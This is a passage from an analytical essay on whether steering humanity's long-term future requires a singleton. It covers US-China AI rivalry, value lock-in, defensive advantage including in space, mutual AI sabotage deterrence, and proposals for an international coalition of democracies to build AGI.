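Meanwhile, the United States and China are still competing over AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump said in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation"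 of AI. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes talks on cooperation harder.

All this is weak support for premise 3, which is about powers that want to bind themselves and can't. A government that wants to stay ahead isn't trying to bind itself, so its failure to do so is little evidence about whether it could. Better evidence would be an attempt at a real limit, with inspections, that collapsed because neither side could trust the other, but the two countries haven't yet made such an attempt.

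An agreement inside the United States is even weaker evidence about rival powers. In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is not legally binding, but Congress could make its terms law and have courts enforce them against every American company, whereas nobody could impose and enforce such terms on the United States and China.

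### When an agreement becomes a singleton

If the two blocs solved these problems and signed an effective treaty, they might then have a singleton in the broad sense, which allows several parties to share control. That would depend on how the treaty worked.

If the agreement between the two blocs relied on deposits, either bloc could forfeit its deposit and leave, so there would be no singleton. Programs that read each other's code could hold both blocs to their promise, but they would not restrain a third power that grew strong enough to launch its own probes. A treaty bot that could stop both blocs and any newcomer would have the power to prevent threats to its supremacy, which is half of Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

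A singleton must also control the major features of its domain, and an effective treaty would tend to acquire that control. Besides banning launches, it would have to limit growth in military strength on Earth and cover AI development, because a much better AI could defeat the treaty bot. It would have to apply to companies and small countries too. Once the blocs had closed every way to escape the delay, their treaty would govern territory, weapons and much of the world's most important industry. A fully effective agreement would therefore be a singleton in the broad sense, though both blocs would keep their own governments. Anyone who could control the treaty bot would also have power over both blocs, which is a reason to be careful about building one.

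But the blocs might not need a fully effective agreement. In the example with fast inspections, each bloc waits because it would gain little by going first, and either could end the arrangement at any time. Such a truce isn't a singleton under any definition of the term. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting the fifty years the blocs want.

The same truce would have less than a 1% chance of lasting five hundred years. It could give the blocs time to reflect, but it couldn't protect whatever they then decided to do. To protect that, they would need an agreement that nobody could leave, or a world in which it no longer mattered much if somebody left, because each power could keep what it had.

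## Whether each power could keep its own course without agreement

The fourth premise of the argument for a singleton is that no power can safely keep its own course while ignoring the rest. If each power could instead keep what it had whatever its neighbours did, the two blocs would need neither a ruler nor a treaty to protect what they decided after fifty years of reflection. To do so, a power would have to stop its aims from changing over a very long time and hold enough territory and resources to act on them while its rivals grew stronger.

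### Storing values

Past rulers could not keep their aims in force for long because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, and later readers reinterpreted their laws. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost all the work humans do, could remove these obstacles. An AI that shared its makers' aims could apply them to questions the makers never considered. It would not age, and since its mind would be a computer file, its owners could copy it exactly.

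Computers can protect a file from decay almost without limit. Suppose seven sites each hold a copy of the AI, and each bit in a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year. Once a year the sites compare copies and correct any differences by majority vote. A lasting error then requires the same bit to flip in at least four copies in the same year. For an AI of a trillion bits, the chance of any lasting error in a billion years is about 3.5%. Three copies would produce about three lasting errors every year. These figures assume that copies fail independently, so the scheme does not protect against a saboteur who reaches all seven sites.

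MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains how a government could build an institution around such a file. The government would train an AI to enforce a constitution and design its military and police robots to obey that constitution. The AI systems doing the daily work would keep learning, so their goals might drift. To catch this, the government would regularly load the original AI and have it examine them. If any had drifted, the government could reset them to an earlier state. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

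However, the original AI would know nothing of what had happened since its creation. If the working systems had developed ideas it lacked, it would have to learn them before it could judge them, and the learning might change its own goals. The scheme also assumes that engineers can give an AI exactly the goal they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably.

A single country could do this within its own borders without a world ruler, and MacAskill thinks the result could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of global power.

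A power could preserve a way of changing its values rather than freeze today's values, which would defeat the purpose of steering. For example, a bloc could protect a fifty-year debate followed by a vote, and leave the result open. It would still have to choose the procedure well. MacAskill imagines someone who edits his own mind so that he wants to obey a religious teacher and wants to keep that desire. Obeying the teacher gives him a procedure for settling every later question, but no argument is likely to make him give it up.

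### Why early choices might last

MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. He is responding to the many people who doubt that anything done this century could shape the distant future, because history so far has been in constant flux. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly define a feature of the world as locked in once there are far fewer ways it could plausibly turn out than before. A locked-in feature can still change under this definition, so a society that will certainly alternate between boom and bust forever is locked in too.

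MacAskill argues that the main causes of change may end. Leaders might no longer die, and AI advisers could help them avoid blunders. If people eventually discovered everything important, new inventions would stop upsetting the existing order.

A regime wouldn't need all of this from the start. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, a government secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, uses those to secure the next forty, and so on. If it had a 5% chance of failing in each period, it would have a 60% chance of getting through ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years. If the risk started at 5% and halved with each period, it would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

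MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and someone who expects slow AI progress could reasonably give a much lower figure. The argument also depends on outsiders leaving the regime alone, which they might do because one group dominates the world or because attacking is too hard.

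### Whether values and competition will decouple

Some people expect that the spread of a set of values will stop depending on how well its holders compete. They rely on Christiano's point that patient agents can compete first and pursue their other aims later. People disagree mainly about how much an agent must give up to make sure that its successors still want the same things.

If a careful AI checks each successor thoroughly, its line might double every generation and never change its values. If a reckless AI skips the checks, its line might triple, but with only 60% of each generation keeping its parent's values. After ten generations, the careful line would have 1,024 members. The reckless line would have 59,049, of which about 357 would still have the founder's values. The careful AI would therefore have done better by its own values than the reckless one by its own. But its line would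 make up less than 2% of the total, and almost all the rest would have values that neither founder chose.

The gap in this example is large because checking takes a lot of resources. For a superintelligence the burden might be negligible, since the computing power needed to examine a successor is tiny compared with the damage a disloyal one could do. It might also have to solve the problem only once, because after working out its own goals clearly, it could pass them on through any number of upgrades. On this view, recklessness would be an advantage for only a handful of generations.

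The opposing view is that the problem gets harder as the minds trying to solve it become more capable. A superintelligence could probably vet a human-level mind in minutes, but its own successor would be another superintelligence, perhaps with an unfamiliar design, and it might not understand its own goals well enough to copy them. If checking slowed growth by only 1% per generation, then after ten generations a lineage that checked its successors would be 90% as large as one that didn't, but after a thousand it would be about 1/23,000 as large.

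Recklessness should be most advantageous where there are plenty of unclaimed resources. Britain lost control of its American colonies, but English language and law spread much further than they would have if it had refused to let anyone settle beyond its control. Once everything has an owner, populations can't keep growing on average, and multiplying quickly is less of an advantage.

Neither side has direct evidence about minds that can redesign themselves. The human societies that work hardest to enforce conformity are not the most powerful, which suggests that maintaining stability makes a society less powerful. But no government has been able to edit its citizens' values directly, so AI might lose much less power by staying stable.

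This matters less to a power with secure borders. It can check its successors slowly and let others outnumber it, as long as faster-growing powers can't take what it already holds.

### Holding ground

A defensive advantage exists when territory or resources are much easier to hold than to take. Assadi points out that a strong enough advantage would remove the need for collective action, because a power could ignore its competitors without losing influence over the future.

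His historical example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers were displacing hunter-gatherers elsewhere, but for a long time they could not sail to the most remote islands. The Andamanese could therefore keep hunting and gathering, however much more land and food the farmers had.

The later history of the Andamanese makes the example less reassuring. They had been protected by the limits of other people's ships, which they did not control. The British founded a penal colony on the islands in 1858, and within about a century disease and violence had reduced the Great Andamanese from several thousand people to a few dozen. The people of North Sentinel Island still live much as they did, but the Indian government could land there whenever it liked. Their safety depends partly on a stronger power's decision to forbid visits, which is not a defensive advantage.

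How much advantage would a slower-growing power need? Suppose two powers start out equal, and an attacker needs k times the defender's resources to win. If the attacker's annual growth rate is higher by a constant gap d, the defender is safe for:

years of safety = ln(k) ÷ d

| Resources an attacker needs, relative to the defender | Years of safety if the gap is 1 percentage point | Years of safety if the gap is 10 percentage points |
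|---|---|---|
| 3 times | about 110 | about 11 |
| 100 times | about 460 | about 46 |
| 1 million times | about 1,380 | about 138 |

If one power keeps growing faster than the other by a constant margin, it eventually overcomes any finite advantage the slower one has. But growth can't continue forever. If it stopped for both powers after a century with a gap of one percentage point, the faster one would have 2.7 times the resources of the slower one, and a three-to-one advantage would keep the slower one safe permanently. With a gap of ten points, the slower one would need an advantage of more than 22,000 to one.

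The advantage can also change. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways around them. Nuclear weapons currently protect some countries that are much weaker than their enemies. By Assadi's figures, North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. If one nuclear power alone learned to block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without becoming any richer.

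Rapid progress in AI makes it harder for each power to keep its own course. MacAskill expects that in an intelligence explosion, in which AI quickly improves itself, a small lead would grow so fast that one country or alliance would end up far ahead of all others. A power that hoped to defend itself in the long run would first have to get through that period.

### Defence in space

Distance might eventually give defenders an advantage that no later invention could remove. In a video for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin draws on work by the AI researcher Beren Millidge to argue that known physics strongly favours the defender in a war between galaxies. Whoever settled a galaxy first would then probably keep it.

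Conquest looks especially hard. A passage in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that an invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. Its home galaxy can provide the energy to launch it, but it must carry its own fuel for braking. Suppose a ship travels at half the speed of light and brakes with a rocket whose exhaust speed is a tenth of the speed of light. Under the relativistic rocket equation, it needs 243 tonnes at the start of braking for every tonne that arrives. The defenders' ancestors had a similar fuel requirement when they settled the galaxy, but they met no resistance, and the defenders have had time to build up industry since. An invader might save some fuel by dragging a magnetic sail through the thin gas between the stars.

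Lasers don't need to brake, and they give no warning, because the first light to reach the target is the attack. But an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker has to predict where the target will be after five million years. As 80,000 Hours explains, stars move predictably enough to hit over such periods, while anything that deliberately changes course could be almost anywhere. A free-floating habitat that changed its speed by just one metre a second would end up about a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun away from its predicted position.

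However, the most efficient way to use a star's energy may be to build enormous structures around it, and those might be too slow to dodge attacks. A civilization that gave them up would be safer but poorer. An attacker who only wanted to cause damage could also fire at the stars themselves. So defenders might be able to keep their territory but not stop others from ruining it, in which case they would still have to worry about threats.

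These arguments are based on weapons that physicists can describe today. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* warns that its writer is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about particular points. A mature civilization might have weapons that nobody has thought of yet. If someone could set off a destructive chain reaction that spread through space at close to the speed of light, distance would delay the damage but not prevent it.

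Defence is harder within the solar system, where the two blocs would begin. Light from Mars reaches Earth in 3 to 22 minutes, and a city can't move out of the way. Satellites are easy to find and hard to armour, which favours whoever strikes first. An article in the science magazine Nautilus cites Ian Crawford and Stephen Baxter's point that Earth's strong gravity would speed up any meteor an enemy directed at it. The article concludes that everyone in the solar system is so vulnerable that the harm from a war would outweigh the benefits. This would be peace through deterrence, which works only against enemies who can be identified and have something to lose.

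The expansion of the universe would protect powers more reliably. Assadi, citing Ord, notes that in tens of billions of years it will separate groups of galaxies so that nothing in one group can affect another. A power that competed hard until then could afterwards pursue whatever it valued in complete safety. But it would have to postpone most of what it valued, and Assadi is unsure that anyone would do so. Two powers in the same group would also stay within reach of each other, because gravity holds each group together, and isolation would protect only what each power had already claimed.

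Strong defence makes those early claims more valuable. MacAskill observes that under a finders-keepers rule, whoever is most powerful when settlement begins will hold most of the territory from then on, and under an auction, whoever is richest will. The race could also be short. He estimates that sending a small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond it, would take minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

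Strong defence would therefore make the two blocs' fifty-year delay harder to keep, because each has more reason to start early if nobody can ever take back what it claims. Once they had divided the stars, they might be able to ignore each other, but they would still have to settle that division by agreement or by a race.

### Weapons that borders cannot stop

A power with secure borders could still face the dangers Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which don't require an invasion. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly beneficial balls and some that do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

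In his best-known example, he imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. They are hard to make because they need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew this in advance. If anyone could have released the same energy by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, billions of people could have destroyed a city. A few would have done it out of hatred, madness or a wish to extort money, and no army at the border could have stopped them.

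Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". Governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, nothing can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any act will appeal to someone. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of this condition. He doesn't claim to know this is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident it is false.

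Some of his other examples involve states or ordinary consumers instead of terrorists. If a great power could safely destroy its rivals by striking first, and feared that they would do the same, it might attack. And if the climate had been much more sensitive to carbon dioxide, billions of people could have caused a catastrophe just by heating their homes and driving to work.

Policing its own territory protects a power from the terrorists only if the other powers do the same. Suppose each of ten powers contains 100 groups that could build a weapon able to devastate the world. If each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year, the world has less than a 1% chance of avoiding such an attack for fifty years. If nine of the powers police their groups perfectly and the tenth does nothing, that chance rises to about 61%, and the nine can't reduce the remaining 39% risk without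 dealing with the tenth.

Bostrom's main remedies are policing good enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. If he is right that the world may need them, premise 4 is true for as long as everyone lives within reach of the same weapons. Many states could do the policing separately, so this doesn't show that there must be a single ruler. But each state would need some way to make sure the others were doing it too.

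The danger has limits. Defences against some weapons could become cheap, such as air filters and rapid vaccines against engineered diseases. A home-made bomb can't reach another star, and no small group could hit thousands of settlements at once. If so, the dangerous period would be while nearly everyone still lived on one planet, which is also when early superintelligence would arrive.

### Atrocities behind secure borders

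A world of secure powers would have a moral drawback even if none of them ever harmed another. In 1979 Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, ending a regime that had killed well over a million of its own people. Vietnam acted mainly for its own security, but it could do so only because Cambodia could be invaded. If defence always won, no other country could have removed the Khmer Rouge.

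Suppose ten secure powers have equal resources. Nine use theirs in the best possible way, and the tenth fills its territory with suffering. Under MacAskill's tentative weights for bad things, the whole future would be worth 50% of the best feasible one if suffering counts four times as much as the good that the same resources could produce, and less than nothing if it counts ten times as much. This case is extreme, since even cruel rulers usually spend most of their resources on other things, but it shows how one bad power could cancel out the good that many others achieve.

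The other powers could still offer trade or payment in exchange for better treatment of the victims, unless the ruler valued cruelty for its own sake. They could take in refugees, if the regime let anyone leave. MacAskill points out that a future ruler might design citizens who approved of the regime, and few of them would want to leave.

Limits would be easier to set before the powers became secure. When dividing the stars, they could ban the worst cruelties and have treaty bots enforce the ban in every territory. A power that accepted such bots would no longer keep its own course without agreement. Someone who thinks it vital to prevent atrocities everywhere therefore has a reason to want common enforcement even if premise 4 is false. But a singleton could commit atrocities itself, with nobody outside to stop it.

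### Assadi's lower bound

Strong defence is the last of three ways Assadi gives to avoid an evolutionary future, after a world government and strong coordination. If there are no other ways, multiplying the chances that each one fails, in that order, gives a minimum for the chance of such a future.

Assadi gives no estimates. With invented inputs of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is 0.21. A bound below 0.01 would require inputs averaging near 0.2, or much more confidence about one of them. For instance, someone who kept the first two at 0.7 and 0.6 would have to be nearly 98% sure that defence would be strong. Assadi concludes that nobody should dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary future without very confident beliefs of this kind.

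These figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of AI. In a footnote, Assadi multiplies the result by the probability that this happens. If there were a 20% chance of extinction or an AI takeover first, 0.21 would fall to about 0.17.

The last input has to be the chance that defence is weak in a world without a government or strong coordination. Such a world might have no government because nobody could conquer it. If so, defence is more likely to be strong there than in general, and using an overall estimate of weak defence would make the bound too high.

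The bound also depends on there being no other way to escape an evolutionary future, and there seem to be at least two. Uncontrolled competition might happen to lead somewhere people would have chosen anyway, which Assadi would not call an evolutionary future. Goldstein and Salib's optimism about markets suggests how this could happen. Selection might also be too weak to matter, for example if superintelligent minds passed on their values perfectly and every resource had an owner within very few generations. If there were a 30% chance of some such escape when all three of Assadi's conditions failed, the bound would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15.

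Even a lasting government of all humanity might not solve the problem. Assadi mentions Finnveden's point that the problem returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet, and a human government would have no authority over aliens.

A more practical problem is that the formula treats each condition as either strong or absent, when weaker versions could work together. Suppose one of the two blocs spends its fifty years reflecting while the other keeps growing. If their growth rates differ by ten percentage points, the slower bloc will be safe at the end only if an attacker needs about 148 times its resources to win. If a modest agreement on military growth keeps the gap to one point, the slower bloc will be safe if an attacker needs about 1.7 times its resources. Neither the agreement nor this smaller defensive advantage would protect the bloc on its own.

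## How a singleton could come about

Steering would require a singleton if neither agreements nor strong defences could protect a chosen course. The way the singleton formed would then affect how much steering it allowed. Whoever held power at the start could decide which of its laws later generations were allowed to change. A singleton that began by imposing one fixed vision of the future could fail to steer even if it ended every arms race.

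One actor could pull far ahead of everyone else, a coalition could pull ahead together, or countries could gradually agree to unite.

### How a small lead could grow

A country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. By Assadi's figures, industrial Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and China and the United States each already produce about 15%. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. That would be a much larger change than Britain's, whose output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 75%, while reaching 95% would require a factor of more than 100.

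Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses a lower estimate of Britain's rise, a factor of eight, and a higher estimate of the current US share, about a quarter. On those figures, a rise like Britain's would give the United States about 70% of world output.

Passing half matters because AI could change how economies grow. At present a richer country can't simply buy more workers, but with AI and robots it could turn output into labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger. Forethought illustrates this with the formula:

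output after t years = starting output ÷ (1 − k × starting output × t)

Suppose two blocs neither trade nor copy each other, one has 60% of world output and the other 40%, and k is such that the larger bloc doubles its output in 15 years. The smaller bloc's output grows by only half in that time, so the larger bloc's share rises to 67%. That share reaches 86% after 27 years and 98% a few months before the 30-year mark. The formula gives infinite output at 30 years, so it must fail before then, but the gap between the blocs could become enormous first.

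A country with a quarter of world output couldn't do this alone, because the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country with more than half could stop trading with the others. Even if that temporarily reduced everyone's output by two-thirds, the country would still have the largest economy and pull ahead.

Forethought finds fairly convincing the objection that countries that are behind can copy the leader. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had invented. To prevent copying, an American government would have to stop its companies from selling their best products abroad and give up large gains from trade, since most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. If American AI systems taught German workers to build robots in German factories, the robots would be in Germany. Secrets might become easier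 to keep once AI systems did all the research, because no human employee would know enough to leak them. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop the copying.

A superintelligence might also give its owners control before their economy had grown much. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests the first project to build one might be able to disarm other militaries without bloodshed, block rival projects and claim the resources of space. The project would already have had to decide whom its AI should obey, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. Unless others stepped in quickly, that board would become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it. This scenario, which Forethought calls speculative, depends on AI improving very quickly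 and on one project achieving this mostly by itself.

### How close the competitors are

Recent evidence shows that many developers have models of similar capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' scores on many tests into a single index. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

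The gap in AI capabilities is wider between countries than between companies. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. So at least until then, the lead was passing between American companies, which the US government could merge or take over. The index mostly covers publicly released models, and a company may have a better one that it hasn't released.

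These gaps are small at the present pace of progress, but they could matter much more if AI systems took over AI research. If that made research ten times faster, a country seven months ahead would make almost six years' worth of present-day progress before its rival could begin the same speed-up. If research were only twice as fast, it would make 14 months' worth. The rival might still catch up later if progress slowed or it stole the new methods, so the leader would have a limited time to make its advantage permanent. As Assadi points out, several countries could also speed up almost simultaneously, so that none of them got far ahead. We can't yet tell which of these will happen, because nobody has observed research at such speeds.

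### Sabotage

A country that expected to fall hopelessly behind in AI would have a reason to sabotage the leader's project before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this could discourage any country from trying to dominate the others. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States can already cripple a rival's AI project with cyberattacks and other means, so a government that expects sabotage may decide not to start a project its rivals would find threatening. They are describing where the major powers may be heading, not calling for attacks, and they suggest ways to make the situation stable.

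*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip factories. It adds that a standoff involving such sabotage may arise by default.

But the threat may not work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that it deters only governments that already believe in it, and that attackers may be unable to do enough damage. Better chips and algorithms would also probably make any standoff temporary. Trying to enforce the threat could lead to nuclear escalation, although an unrestrained race could too. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), share this doubt about the threat in their essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

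Sabotage is less likely to stop a project that finishes quickly. If rivals had a 20% chance each month of finding and crippling a project, its chance of finishing would be about 7% if it needed a year and 51% if it needed three months. The threat of sabotage would be weakest in a rapid intelligence explosion, which is also when one country would be most likely to gain a decisive lead.

Successful sabotage would keep several powers in the contest and might give them more time to reflect. But they wouldn't have agreed to use the time that way, and each would have to keep looking for the others' hidden data centres.

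If one project did succeed, whoever controlled it would hold power at first. This would more likely be a government than a company, because a government can watch its companies and seize one that is becoming too powerful. Nobody outside the project would have agreed to its rule. Its controllers could give power back, for example by publishing the AI system for anyone to use, but nobody could force them to. They would also decide how much could be revised later.

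### A coalition of democracies

MacAskill thinks it would be safer for several democracies to build superintelligence together. In the interview with Wiblin, he says that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during this period, but that five are unlikely to all do so. If each had an independent 20% chance, the chance of all five turning authoritarian would be about 1 in 3,000. But the chance of at least one doing so would be 67%, so the benefit depends on whether the others could restrain it. The risks also may not be independent, since the same technology could help aspiring autocrats in every member country.

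Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out terms for such a coalition. The coalition would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced AI systems outside the project, which would pay one or more companies to build them. A near-monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments, which it couldn't do with competitors close behind.

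The United States would own 52% of the project, the other founders 15% between them, and countries that followed the rules 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies wouldn't get votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them.

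The two-thirds voting requirement is weaker than it looks. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or just over two-thirds. The only remaining restraint on it would be that five other founders must agree.

Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and leaders of all the founders could use switches to shut the centres down. The AI would be encrypted and divided among the founders, so that nobody could run it unless six of them agreed. These measures would no longer help once someone had a complete copy and a place to run it.

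Of the proposals for getting to a singleton, this one fits best with leaving the destination open. The treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of the development of artificial general intelligence, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then, very capable AI could have helped people design a better system. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also proposes restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, while developing AI that is good at forecasting and ethical deliberation. Better forecasting and ethical deliberation would help a society find a direction.

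A deadline doesn't guarantee a fair renegotiation. Intelsat's members did replace their interim terms with permanent ones in the 1970s, but no member could use a communications satellite to force its terms on the others. A country with effective control of a superintelligence might see no reason to give up its majority.

Another proposal in the series is a wider convention. When AI crossed certain thresholds, the United States would pause its most advanced development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. This would give more governments a say, but a month is very little time. The delegates who wrote the US constitution took almost four months, and they represented only 12 states. Forethought is itself unsure that enforcement would work.

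### What outsiders would have to accept

The nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. Forethought admits that such a restricted group would be unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way for other countries to gain real influence over American AI. The United States probably wouldn't accept a project in which every country had a say.

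Forethought also argues that the benefits of including everyone would be fairly small. Going from one ruler to a hundred million citizens increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion increases it only about tenfold. Including every country might also make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. But counting the billions of people left out as one more factor of ten ignores the possibility that they want things no member government would think to ask for.

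Countries that stayed out but stopped training advanced systems would get a share of the project's profits, limited access to its AI and a promise that it would not violate their sovereignty. Those that kept training them would lose all AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder. Taiwan could not be a founder either, even though it makes most of the world's advanced chips, because Forethought hopes this would make China more willing to take part.

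An outsider would have good reason to distrust the promise about sovereignty. This is the commitment problem again, since nobody else could make the coalition keep its word once it had superintelligence. A country that didn't believe the promise might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. Forethought recognises this danger and recommends credible reassurances, but it is hard for a much stronger party to make its reassurances credible.

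Members of a bloc might have reasons to worry too. Forethought imagines a hundred equally wealthy people, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Afterwards, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Countries that foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, unless a shared ideology or some reliable commitment held it together.

Wiblin told MacAskill that people online had called the plan dystopian because an American-led project would have to eliminate its competitors. MacAskill agreed there was "a huge tension" between the plan and his preference for spreading power widely. He defended it mainly as better than a project run by the United States alone, which he thinks is the likely alternative.

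### Gradual consent

A singleton could also form slowly as countries hand over their powers by agreement. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that humanity will eventually form a singleton of some kind. He notes that hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and that countries have since built regional alliances and multinational organisations. If this trend continues, it will end with a single unit at the top. Better surveillance technology would make central control easier, while better cryptography would make it harder.

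Assadi sees a similar trend in the history of life, from single cells to complex bodies to ant colonies and wolf packs. But he also observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A trend toward larger units could stop at two or three great powers, and it has sometimes reversed. Since 1945, for example, the break-up of empires has helped increase United Nations membership from 51 countries to 193. Still, the lack of a world state so far is weak evidence about the future, because for most of history no ruler could send an order around the world in less than several months.

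Jebari and Adler (2025) make a more detailed case in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies. They draw on three schools of international relations theory to argue that humanity will probably unify if it doesn't go extinct first.

Realists think states put survival first because no authority protects them. Nuclear weapons allow even a small state to destroy a large one, so some realists concluded that states would do better to accept a common power. James Burnham predicted in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead to either a world empire or the destruction of civilization. Daniel Deudney prefers a system in which separate authorities must agree before anyone can use nuclear weapons, because he thinks a world state would concentrate too much power.

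Alexander Wendt, a constructivist, starts from people's desire to be recognised as equals, for which they sometimes risk their lives. A dominant group has to spend resources suppressing those who demand recognition, and it gets little satisfaction from the respect of people it looks down on. Equal recognition is therefore more stable, but a state can always withdraw it and attack. Wendt concludes that only a world state could make recognition secure, and guesses that one will form within about 200 years.

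Liberals expect trade to make war too expensive, and expect countries to keep using international institutions because building new ones is harder. They also expect democracy to spread, and democracies rarely fight each other. The end point would be a close union of states, something like the European Union.

The three schools' predictions range from a state with a monopoly on force to a union of sovereign countries, which makes their agreement less impressive. Jebari and Adler count all of these as a "world system of governance", which has to reduce the risk of war, settle disputes with an authority that people accept, and make cooperation much easier. A singleton requires more than that. A worldwide European Union might meet their definition, but any member could leave, as Britain did in 2020, and build up its own forces.

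Realists also disagree among themselves. John Mearsheimer argues that states won't submit to institutions that serve the interests of the strongest, and that oceans make it too hard for any state to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler reply that satellites, drones and cyberweapons have made distance less of a barrier. They don't answer his point about institutions, which liberals dispute.

Timing is a bigger problem for steering. Apart from Wendt, the theorists don't say when unification will happen. Jebari and Adler expect it within a few centuries, partly because trade rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. Most of that rise came by 2008, when trade had already reached about 60%. Unification that took two centuries would probably come too late to help people decide how to use early superintelligence. It could still matter if several powers survived that period and stayed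 roughly equal.

A catastrophe could speed up the formation of a singleton. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thinks a war fought with weapons of mass destruction might build support for a singleton. But institutions founded after a war tend to reflect who won it. Five victors of the Second World War gave themselves permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council, and nobody can amend the UN Charter without the consent of all five. They have kept these privileges for over eighty years, though the balance of power has changed a great deal. A singleton founded in similar haste could preserve its founders' privileges for much longer.

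If a singleton formed without a catastrophe, existing governments would hold power at the start, and most of them would have agreed to it, though their citizens might have had less say. According to Assadi, Hanson has suggested that national elites could merge into a single global elite and become a kind of world government without anyone formally deciding to create one. Gradual consent would leave the most room for revision at first, because countries could test each new institution and withdraw if it worked badly. Countries would have to lose that freedom at some point, since a union that anyone can leave can't hold its members to a common course. Wendt's world state is stable because it can stop countries from leaving.

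Assadi thinks any world government would probably arise through both consent and force, because it is much easier to imagine nearly every country joining voluntarily than all of them. Forethought's coalition could develop this way. Nine governments would agree at the start, and others might join because they could no longer compete. The coalition would then have to decide what to do about a nuclear-armed country that refused to join and kept training its own systems.

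## What can go wrong under a singleton, and the proposed safeguards

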